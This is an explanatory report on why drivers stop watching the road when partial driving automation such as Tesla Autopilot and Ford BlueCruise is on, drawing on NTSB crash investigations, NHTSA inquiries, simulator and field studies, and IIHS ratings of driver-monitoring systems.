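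Drivers can react quickly and still take over badly. A startled driver may grab the wheel within a second and swerve into the next lane without checking it, or brake so hard that the car behind hits them. In another experiment that Pandey reviews, drivers who were busy with a spoken task took over as quickly as other drivers but slightly less well. Surrounding traffic made takeovers slower and worse. Researchers therefore also record how hard drivers brake, how close they come to other vehicles and whether they leave the lane.

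### The barrier at Mountain View

On March 23, 2018, a man was driving a Tesla Model X south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), he was in a carpool lane, second from the left. The lane to its left led to an exit. Where the two lanes split, white lines marked a gore area, the triangle of pavement between a main road and a ramp that vehicles should not enter.

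The Tesla moved left into a triangular area that ended at a concrete divider. It sped up from 62 mph to about 71, as Cars.com reported in *NTSB Reports Tesla Model X Accelerated Into Barrier in Fatal Crash*. Nobody braked or steered away, and the crash killed the driver.

A system that steers between two lines can easily mistake a gore area, the triangle of pavement where lanes split, for a lane. At the start of the triangle, the lines on either side spread apart with clear pavement between them, much like a lane. The car's acceleration also fits this explanation, because cruise control would have returned to its set speed if the software detected no vehicle ahead in the triangle. Both the steering and the acceleration were wrong, but each would have looked like normal operation on the display.

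Tesla stressed the driver's part. In a statement quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020), the company said its logs showed several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive, and no hands detected on the wheel in the last six seconds. It said the driver had a clear view of the divider for about five seconds and 150 meters (about 490 feet). Hard braking from 71 mph would have stopped the car in roughly 190 feet, which left some three seconds to notice, understand and act. An attentive driver could probably have done it, but the car gave no warning that it was about to drive into the divider.

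The NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered the car into the gore area, and that the driver had not responded because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on the system. It also criticized how Tesla checked that drivers were engaged.

Wang and colleagues cite a study by Louw and colleagues in which lane keeping failed without warning. Drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly and left their lane more often. In another study, by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, drivers braked later after an unannounced failure than when driving manually.

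Wang and colleagues tested whether a better display would help by putting 48 drivers in a simulator that projected information onto the road scene ahead. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the software had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. Each driver met six silent failures, including one in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. In these failures, the hazard had no box around it, or the planned path ran straight through it.

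The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and the displays seemed to improve takeovers by raising that awareness. The planned path raised trust the most, which is a doubtful benefit in a system that is about to fail. The boxes also leave drivers with the awkward task of noticing when one is missing. The study is small, with six drivers for each combination of display and lighting, and most were in their twenties or thirties.

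### Red lights and wrong lanes

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can make errors that highway systems cannot, because it also handles junctions. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the system was breaking traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.9 million cars and lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, but no deaths.

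In most of the reports, the car either ran a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic, for example by crossing a double yellow line. NHTSA had six reports of crashes in which a Tesla entered a junction against the signal and collided with other vehicles, and people were hurt in four of them. Several incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the red-light error was repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there. Other drivers reported that the car had gone straight on from a turn-only lane. A single complaint could describe several of these errors.

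In some of the red-light cases, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven on. A driver who has watched it stop correctly has reason to think it has handled the light. If the car then pulls away gently, at 6 feet per second squared, it covers 20 feet in about two and a half seconds, which at many junctions is enough to put it in the path of cross traffic. In that time the driver has to notice the movement, check the light, decide that the car is wrong and brake. A car that moves off is not always making a mistake, because American drivers are often allowed to turn right on red.

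The driver is responsible for obeying traffic laws, but NHTSA's inquiry centers on whether unexpected maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision." Some drivers complained that they had no warning of what the car was about to do.

By December 2025 NHTSA had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media stories. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) added violations at railroad crossings to the alleged defect. For each incident, the agency asked whether the car had alerted the driver and, if so, how long before the violation. For each alleged crash, it asked for a timeline of at least 30 seconds, Tesla's view on whether an attentive driver could have intervened, and a record of how the software had classified the signal and what it had planned to do. These details could show, as the complaints alone cannot, whether the software misread the light or read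 it correctly and drove on anyway.

At Tesla's request, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most answers from January 19 to February 23, 2026. Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. The keyword search had returned many unrelated records, so that figure is not a count of violations. Tesla expected to get through only ten incidents a week for the detailed questions, and said it would probably ask for a second extension.

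In early September 2026 the inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage, and had led to no recall, according to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina. No recall or upgrade of the inquiry had become public by early December 2026. The article also describes a June 2025 incident in Pennsylvania in which a Tesla on Full Self-Driving drove onto a railroad track. The people inside got out, and a freight train hit the car minutes later.

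On July 6, 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left, killing the Honda's 82-year-old driver. Local news reports did not mention automation. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA, which listed the car's driver assistance as "Verified Engaged." The system in use could have been either Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

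### The last second before impact

Some critics of Tesla have claimed that Autopilot switches itself off just before a crash so that the company can say it was not in use. The first half of the claim has some support. In 2022 NHTSA analyzed 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact." The crashes injured 15 people and killed one (Fortune, 2022).

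NHTSA did not say that Tesla had designed the system to switch off before a crash to avoid blame, and there are ordinary explanations. Software that detects an obstacle late may stop steering because it has no safe path to follow. A collision warning sounded in most of the 16 crashes, and automatic emergency braking acted in about half, so other safety functions were responding at the same time.

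Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies must report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it switched off in the last second.

A handover that late is still useless to the driver. Even a driver who braked instantly and as hard as possible would lose only about 20 mph in one second. Whether the driver could have acted earlier matters more. When NHTSA later studied a larger set of Autopilot crashes, it estimated how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 (54%) and for less than two in only eight. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These figures leave out drivers who took over in time to avoid a crash, so they don't show how often takeovers fail.

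The 30-second window also includes crashes in which the driver had switched the system off 20 seconds earlier and then made an ordinary mistake. Tesla's entry for the New Jersey crash therefore may not show whether the automation was still driving when the car reached the stop sign. Determining that would require second-by-second data on the system and on the driver's use of the pedals and wheel.

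## Why do drivers stop paying attention?

The Ford driver who hit the stopped Honda in San Antonio understood what BlueCruise could and could not do, according to the NTSB. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for about one second in total, and his final glance ahead lasted 0.2 seconds. He spent most of the rest looking at the central screen, and later said he had been following directions to a charging station. The NTSB blamed distraction and over-reliance. Over-reliance means using automation without monitoring it properly, or in conditions it was not designed for.

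People look at screens in ordinary cars too, but a driver who is steering has to look up every few seconds to keep the car in its lane. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, describes a coupling between gaze and steering that breaks down when the car steers itself. With lane centering on, a long look at the screen usually has no consequence.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

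People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps for two hours, and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

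People are more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare, even if they are watching only briefly. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people judged short clips of driving scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, viewers needed less than half a second of footage to be right 80% of the time. In another study, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and viewers missed sudden, obvious ones in 57% of trials. Drivers normally have much longer to look, so 57% is not their chance of missing a stopped car. But the San Antonio driver looked at the road for only a fifth of a second, on a nearly empty highway where he had little reason to expect a stopped car.

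In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay mostly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to create this kind of job. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not automate, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at this monitoring, and the operator has to handle the hardest situations with little practice. The operator gets even less practice as the machine improves.

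Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary in 1997. They used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for the neglect of useful automation, for instance after too many false alarms. An operator can misuse automation in this sense without knowingly breaking a rule.

An earlier experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, published in 1993, shows when over-reliance sets in. Volunteers flew a simplified aircraft simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges detected nearly all of the failures. Having something else to attend to therefore matters a good deal, and most drivers have a phone within reach.

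Drivers also learn from each uneventful mile. Someone who looks away for three seconds and finds nothing wrong has some evidence that doing so is safe. If the system needs correcting every eight miles, as it did in AAA's tests of 2019 and 2020 cars, the driver soon gets evidence that it isn't. But if a system needs rescuing only once in 10,000 miles, a commuter who uses it for 100 miles a week has a 96% chance of getting through the first month without a failure, and will wait about two years, on average, to meet one.

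This does not mean that a more reliable system must be more dangerous. If failures happen at a rate *f* per mile, and the driver misses a share *m* of them, the rate of crashes is roughly

*f* × *m*

In a hypothetical example, a system fails once every 100 miles and its driver misses one failure in 1,000, so there is a crash every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the system so that it fails once every 10,000 miles. If the driver now misses one failure in 20, there is a crash every 200,000 miles, but if the driver misses one in four, there is a crash every 40,000 miles. Whether greater reliability makes driving safer therefore depends on how much more likely drivers are to miss a failure as failures become rarer, and nobody has measured that on public roads.

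Other fields provide indirect evidence. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a study by Volvo researchers, cites a 2013 meta-analysis of 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar work. Across those studies, routine performance improved as the degree of automation rose, but operators became less aware of their situation and recovered less well from failures.

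### Four problems that look alike in a crash report

A driver may fail to brake for a stopped car because of any of four problems that people easily lump together as inattention.

| Problem | Where the driver is looking | What the driver thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Mind-wandering | At the road | Something unrelated to driving |
| Deliberate misuse | Often at a phone or screen | "I should be watching, but it will be fine" |
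| False belief about the system | Anywhere | "This car is built to deal with that" |
| Waiting for the car to act | At the hazard | "It's about to brake" |

Mind-wandering is the hardest kind of inattention to study because the driver looks attentive. Researchers use rough signs, such as a driver who stares at the center of the road and stops checking the mirrors and the next lane. Recorded gaze can also mislead. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's camera system registered the driver as looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact. But an image from two seconds before impact shows something resembling a phone in her hand, so she may have been looking at a phone held in her line of sight. The NTSB also estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, about twice the legal limit.

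Deliberate misuse is common enough that researchers readily find it in interviews. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) discusses a study in which Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Some had knowingly broken the rules, for example by defeating the check for hands on the wheel. Others had used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or did not know its limits. Such false beliefs call for a different remedy than deliberate misuse. We can't determine from interviews how many drivers belong in each group, and one driver can belong in both.

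Mukherjee and colleagues quote a guidance document in which NHTSA concedes that a good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may appear to behave identically to an average driver. A driver may go for years without meeting a hazard that exposes the difference, and so can keep a false belief about what the system can do.

Waiting for the car to act is slightly different. A driver may be able to say, when asked, that the system does not brake for everything, yet still expect it to brake this time.

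### Looking at the hazard and not acting

Victor and colleagues studied this on a test track in Sweden with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo SUV, with a backup driver on board, and followed a robot-driven car at up to 43 mph. The SUV had special software that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. Participants could also have seen the obstacle briefly some seconds earlier, from a crest in the road.

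In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but asked them to supervise it anyway, and the car gave no reminders. Eleven of the 30 looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one did so for almost 40 seconds. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself this time, so nobody crashed.

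The car did not brake in the other two experiments. The researchers now gave 16 drivers a written explanation of their duty to supervise and intervene, and had the car show a warning message when they looked away for too long. The warnings largely kept their eyes on the road. Halfway through, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of them hit the garbage bag.

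In the last experiment, 60 drivers had half an hour of training, usually between a day and two weeks before their drive. The training included a video of a car failing to detect an obstacle, and the trainers explained that the driver must brake or steer in that situation. Sixteen drivers still crashed, nine from the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel and seven from the other 30.

In the two experiments without automatic braking, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. One of them later said he or she had not intervened "because I trusted the car."

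Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video of the same 76 drivers to time their responses. Afterward, the drivers had been asked how far they trusted the car to handle the situation. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in the middle did. Typically, the high-trust drivers began steering 1.1 seconds before they reached the obstacle and the low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds before, which at 43 mph is about 70 feet and 120 feet away. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it might not.

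Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers brake or steer when an obstacle grows in their field of view faster than they expect. As the car gets closer, the obstacle grows slowly at first and then very fast. A driver who is waiting for the car to brake expects some of that growth and so reacts later, and in this experiment a delay of one second was enough to cause a crash.

The experiment has weaknesses. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so some who had just hit something may have reported high trust to explain why. The track was empty, the obstacles were soft, and the drivers knew they were in a study. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Nobody drove the same course manually, so there is no baseline. I would also not assume that these 21 drivers were fully attentive and only had a wrong expectation, because a separate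 analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found that 70% of them had looked at the road relatively little during the half hour before.

The failure of the training is probably the result that carries over best to real roads. The participants were car company staff who had recently been told exactly what the car would not do, but thirty minutes of smooth driving seems to have influenced them more.

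### What drivers do over weeks of use

Researchers have studied ordinary use by fitting cars with cameras and lending them to volunteers. Ian Reagan of the IIHS and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the 2017 Volvo S90 this way. Its Pilot Assist is a hands-on Level 2 system. Ten drivers used the cars as their own for four weeks. At first they showed little sign of being less engaged with the automation on. After a month, Reagan said in the IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, they were "more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement" while using it. The signs included handling a phone and taking both hands off the wheel.

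Two more groups then drove the same cars, and *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) compared all three. The team published the study in a journal the next year as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. It covers 29 drivers and about 8,600 highway miles. The table gives the share of time drivers spent on tasks involving the hands and eyes, such as holding a phone, using the car's controls, eating or grooming.

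| Group and weeks | Driving manually | Using Pilot Assist | Hours on Pilot Assist, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12% | 6% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 17% | 19% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 13% | 7% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 10% | 25% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15% | 32% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 19% | 34% | 7.9 |

As the theory of complacency predicts, groups A and B were at first more careful with the automation than without it, and then stopped being careful. But there is little data for group B, whose ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes in weeks 3 and 4 (last column). They spent a quarter of that time, about nine minutes, on other activities, nearly all of it eating, drinking and grooming. One driver could account for a good part of the effect.

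Group C is better evidence about heavy use, and its pattern is different. With Pilot Assist on, these nine drivers were busy with something else about a third of the time from the beginning, twice the share when they drove manually. After adjusting for repeated observations of the same people, Reagan and colleagues estimated that the odds of doing another task were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 4.6. In the last two weeks the ratio was 1.3 and the range included no difference, partly because group C had by then become more distracted in manual driving too.

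The measure is broad, so its figure of a third of the time is less alarming than if it counted only texting. Over all their driving, group C spent 9% of the time holding a phone but only 0.5% manipulating one, and another 2.7% pressing buttons on the steering wheel, some of which set the automation.

In the IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan said that the team could not tie the differences between the groups to the software. Volvo had updated the cars between groups, and a researcher who tried the first update found that lane centering now stayed on past exits and through curves where it used to drop out. More distraction in group C with a steadier system would fit Bainbridge's argument, but group B also drove with that update and hardly used the system. Group C also drove more than twice as many hours as either of the others, and its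 training stressed the benefits of automation, while groups A and B had heard more about its limits. Reagan concluded from the study that all three groups were more distracted with the technology.

Hands-off driving varied even more. In group A it rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of Pilot Assist time, while group B almost never let go of the wheel.

### Where drivers look

Drivers' glances measure attention more directly than the tasks they do. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gaspar and Carney, who gave ten people a Tesla Model S for a week of commuting on a busy interstate and asked them to use Autopilot as much as they were comfortable doing. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances away from the road were longer, and so were their longest periods of barely looking up.

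Tesla owners show the same pattern, which matters because people in borrowed cars may drive more carefully than usual or be trying out a novelty. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, examined 290 occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off on the highway without any emergency. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than after it went off, and fewer of them were related to driving, such as mirror checks. Drivers did not compensate with longer looks ahead, according to a passage from the paper quoted by ScienceAlert.

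In a related paper, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, the same team followed 16 Tesla owners. When Autopilot came on, the share of glances going down or to the central screen immediately rose above 18%, and hands-free driving increased by 32%. Experienced owners evidently look away because the system is on, without needing time to relax on each trip.

*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* used recordings of 19 drivers in Virginia whose cars had driver assistance. Drivers looked away more, and browsed more on their phones, when the systems were on than when they were available but off.

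All these samples are small, but the studies used different cars, drivers and ways of measuring, and each found that drivers look away from the road more with partial automation on. There is less evidence that inattention builds up over weeks, and most of it comes from a few hours of driving by groups A and B.

### What owners believe, and what names do to belief

Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 IIHS paper by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, who surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems, none of which was self-driving. Just over half of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, as did about 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

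Some of the Super Cruise owners who reported feeling comfortable may have meant only that they let go of the wheel, as the system permits, not that they looked away. But a fourfold difference between brands is hard to explain by human nature, so something about the cars, the buyers or the marketing must account for it.

The names of these systems may be one reason. In a study published in 2020, Eric Teoh of the IIHS surveyed about 2,000 American drivers on what they thought was safe with five Level 2 systems, giving them each system's name but not its maker. For "Autopilot," 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names the figure was 33% or lower, even though one of them was Super Cruise, the only one of the five that allowed hands-free driving. The name "Autopilot" seems to have had a large effect, but it had been in the news for years, so people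 who recognized it would also have been influenced by what they had heard about Tesla.

An experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, also from 2020, avoided this problem by using invented names. The researchers introduced about 90 people to the same system either as "AutonoDrive," with a briefing about what it could do, or as "DriveAssist," with a briefing about its limits. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, against 11% in the other group. Since the name and the briefing changed together, the difference can't be attributed to the name alone.

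In 2020, Liza Dixon coined the term "autonowashing" for misleading marketing of these systems. Mukherjee and colleagues use it, as do Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity*. Both papers treat marketing's effect on drivers as established, but neither measured it.

There is fairly good evidence that a system's name changes what people expect before they drive. There is much less evidence that the name still matters after months of ownership, when drivers have their own experience to go on. The owner survey suggests that any effect isn't simple, since Super Cruise has the less suggestive name but its owners were more comfortable. I doubt that renaming a system would do much for people who already own it, though it could matter to buyers in their first weeks. California regulators have acted against Tesla over its names.

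### How much of this is dangerous?

Reagan and colleagues note that drivers tend to take up other tasks when nothing threatening is in view. Drivers also seem to choose when to use automation. Halin and colleagues had 29 people drive the same simulated route six times, with light traffic, heavier traffic, or heavier traffic and roadworks. The drivers could turn adaptive cruise control on and off, and they used it less in more complex conditions. Mental arithmetic made no significant difference to how much they used it.

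If drivers let themselves get distracted only on easy stretches, the share of time they spend distracted overstates the danger. But a stretch can look easy when it isn't. The San Antonio driver was on a straight highway with little traffic, where looking at the navigation would seem safe. Drivers judge by the traffic they can see, and the longer they look away, the more out of date that judgement becomes. Some drivers don't wait for an easy stretch. The Philadelphia driver, who had been drinking, was probably using her phone at night on a curve in a work zone.

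Other studies found that drivers paid fairly good attention. Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2019 on 21 Tesla owners who had driven more than 300,000 miles between them, about a third on Autopilot. The team reviewed nearly 19,000 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and judged that almost half involved a tricky situation. The drivers had dealt with these in time, and the team concluded that they had stayed vigilant enough for the task. In Wang and Zhou's recordings of takeovers, drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead more sharply than a model of human braking predicted, so many of them must have been watching the gap.

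Both results come from people who were probably keener and better informed than the average buyer. Also, 300,000 miles is a small sample for judging whether inattention is dangerous. Americans drive on the order of 100 million miles for each road death, so a modest group of drivers could be dangerously inattentive for years before anything happened to them. Fridman's study is good evidence that drivers cope with the failures they meet often, but it provides little evidence about how they cope with a rare one, such as a stopped car that they meet once.

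Studies of mental workload also have mixed results. Halin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi that found no significant difference between manual driving and Level 2. Reagan and colleagues describe experiments by McDonnell and others on real interstates, in which drivers who had spent six weeks with a system had a higher workload when using it than when driving without it. If supervising is hard work, some drivers are clearly doing it, and the effort might explain why others stop.

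Results from simulators and test tracks call for some caution, because a simulated crash hurts nobody and the equipment can be odd. In Halin and colleagues' simulator, pressing the brake while cruise control was on had no effect, so drivers had to find a button. *Adaptive automation*, another simulator study, found that people looked away from the road more when automation stood by as a backup, which agrees with the field studies. They also scored slightly better on their other task, with a median of 9.0 points out of 10 against 8.5 when driving manually. So they used the backup to get more done, as people do on real roads. But simulators cannot give a believable estimate of how often drivers would crash, and the 28% in the Volvo experiment is not one either.

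It is less clear how much looking away raises the risk of a crash when partial automation is on. Most of the evidence on distraction comes from manual driving, and the risk should be lower when the car is holding its lane and its distance. Reagan and colleagues make this point, but add that nobody has yet demonstrated it. Partial automation does protect a distracted driver against the two most common consequences, drifting out of the lane and running into slowing traffic. It is much less effective at preventing a collision with a stopped vehicle. At 75 mph, a driver who looks at a screen for four seconds covers 440 feet, about twice the distance the car needs to stop.

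## Can the car make its driver keep watching?

No car can measure attention directly, so driver-monitoring systems infer it from either force on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's gaze. If the signal stays outside its limits for longer than a set time, the car alerts the driver, and the alerts get stronger if the driver doesn't respond. Some cars eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the driver-assistance system for the rest of the trip.

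### Force on the steering wheel

The older method uses a sensor that measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. A driver holding the wheel usually makes small corrections that the sensor can detect. When lane centering is on, the software starts an alert if it detects no torque for too long.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, recorded this sequence in 2020 Tesla Model 3s, whose Autopilot relied on torque alone at the time. (Tesla has since begun to use its cabin camera as well.)

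| Stage | What the driver sees and hears | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A gray icon of hands on a wheel, a message to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light, no sound | Up to about 15 seconds |
| 2 | A red icon, faster flashing, one short tone | 3 seconds on average, 10 at most |
| 3 | The same, with two short tones | About 9 seconds on average, together with stage 4 |
| 4 | A large red icon and a continuous tone, while the car slows and Autopilot locks the driver out | See stage 3 |

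The timing varied with the driver's behavior and the road, and three times the car skipped from the first stage to the last. At 70 mph, a driver who misses the silent first stage can travel more than 1,500 feet before hearing anything.

Drivers can satisfy the sensor without looking up. They ended 66% of the alerts by nudging the wheel and 14% by turning a dial on it that normally sets the speed. In 126 cases they nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. A driver can also hang a weight on one side of the wheel to pull on it constantly. The IIHS's test protocol, *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), includes a test for this trick using an adjustable ankle weight of up to five pounds.

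The sensor can also fail to detect a hand on the wheel. In 52% of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, presumably too still to register. The same was true at the start of eight of the nine lockout sequences with usable video. A driver who gets an alert while holding the wheel has good reason to consider it a nuisance. Some carmakers instead use a touch-sensitive rim, which can detect a resting hand, but it can't detect where the driver is looking either.

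The 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, shows how little this method could require of a driver in its early form. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of that time. It was still on when the Tesla hit the truck. In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to develop a better way of checking that drivers were engaged, and it repeated the request after the Mountain View crash. It considers five of the carmakers' responses acceptable and one unacceptable.

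### Cameras that follow the eyes

The newer method points a camera at the driver's face. On the 2022 Mach-E, the camera sits on top of the steering column. Software estimates the driver's head position and gaze direction, then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the central screen, the instrument panel, a side window or the footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is in the windshield zone.

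When the driver has looked away from the windshield for five continuous seconds, the car gives a visual alert and a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the first alert is only visual and the chime follows three seconds later. The car then gives a continuous sound and a vibration. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines. A 0.2-second glance at the windshield normally resets the five-second timer.

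A camera provides much better evidence of attention than steering-wheel torque does, and the NTSB credits Ford with an improvement for using both. But the camera measures only where the driver is looking, so it can miss a distracted driver. In the Philadelphia crash, the car alerted the driver 26 seconds before impact because she had looked away. In the last five seconds it registered her as looking at the windshield, although she was probably using a phone.

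NTSB investigators put a man in another Mach-E, matched her seating position and had him look at a phone resting on top of the steering wheel. Whether he held the phone upright or sideways, the software consistently recorded that he was looking at the windshield. When he looked at points just below the windshield, it correctly recorded that he was not looking at the windshield. The camera is on the steering column and cannot capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windshield, including a phone held there.

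Ford also did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Another Ford feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it works only when the driver is steering, so it was no use in hands-free mode, when a drowsy driver is most likely to go unnoticed.

### The last half minute in San Antonio

The San Antonio driver looked back and forth between the central screen and the road:

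| Seconds before impact | Where he was looking | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 second |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 seconds |

Each look at the road was long enough to reset Ford's timer, so he got no alert in those five seconds. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each recorded look at the screen was also shorter than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for a single glance in its design guidelines for in-car devices. The danger came from looking back and forth between the screen and the road, a pattern neither rule covers.

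Euro NCAP has rules for such patterns. According to the NTSB's summary, a car must do three things to get Euro NCAP's top safety rating. It must alert a driver who looks away for more than three seconds. It must detect repeated short glances that add up to 10 seconds away from the road in any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road may restart the count. It must also detect a phone held at certain positions on the wheel, including the top. Ford's system in these cars did none of these things.

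Whether the 10-second rule would have helped in San Antonio depends on what the driver did before those last five seconds. Ford's remotely collected data include two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for either five or eight seconds. The NTSB adds these two glances to the four seconds he spent looking at the screen at the end, and concludes that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems slightly too high, because most of the first glance came before the 30 seconds began. Without that part, the total is 10 to 13 seconds, though it could be larger, since the records don't show where he was looking the rest of the time.

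The two long glances alone add up to at least 10 seconds within a 30-second span. If he did not look at the road for two seconds between them, he reached Euro NCAP's limit no later than 8 seconds before impact, when Ford's second alert came. If he did look for two seconds, the count restarted, and he may not have reached the limit. The NTSB is right that Ford's rule ignored a dangerous pattern, but the evidence does not establish that Euro NCAP's 10-second rule would have alerted him sooner than Ford's did.

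The three-second rule would more certainly have made a difference, because it would have moved the chime from 8 seconds before impact to 10 or 13. But the chime he got came when the Honda was nearly 900 feet ahead, far enough for him to stop comfortably. He must have looked up, because the alerts did not escalate, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again. An earlier chime might have had the same result. A system that kept up the alert until he had watched the road for two seconds would have given him a better chance of noticing the Honda.

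In its 2026 report, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The systems would have to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it, and give alerts early enough to minimize the time drivers spend looking away. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, while the European Union already requires new cars to warn distracted drivers.

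### What the ratings found

The NTSB notes that Consumer Reports, a product-testing organization, began rating partial automation in 2023. The IIHS tested 14 systems from nine carmakers in 2024. According to the IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), only Teammate, on the Lexus LS, was rated "acceptable." Systems on the GMC Sierra and the Nissan Ariya were rated "marginal," and the other 11 were rated "poor."

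The engineers tried to defeat each system. They covered the driver-facing camera with foil, draped cheesecloth over the driver's face, and had the driver look down at the steering wheel or hold a foam block the size of a phone. They ran most tests three times and counted the worst result.

| What the IIHS required | Systems that met all of it |
|---|---|
| React to a covered camera or face, lowered eyes or head, and occupied hands | None |
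| Give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, and add a third or start slowing by 20 | Lexus Teammate, GM Super Cruise, two Ford systems |
| Start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and lock the driver out | GM Super Cruise |
| Work only with the seat belt, emergency braking and lane departure prevention on | Lexus Teammate, GM Super Cruise, Nissan's hands-free ProPILOT Assist 2.0 |

Super Cruise appears in three of the four rows but was rated only marginal overall. It lost points for changing lanes without driver input and for switching off lane centering when the driver steers. Seven systems gave no two-part alert in the first 15 seconds. The two Tesla systems ran software from before the December 2023 Autopilot recall.

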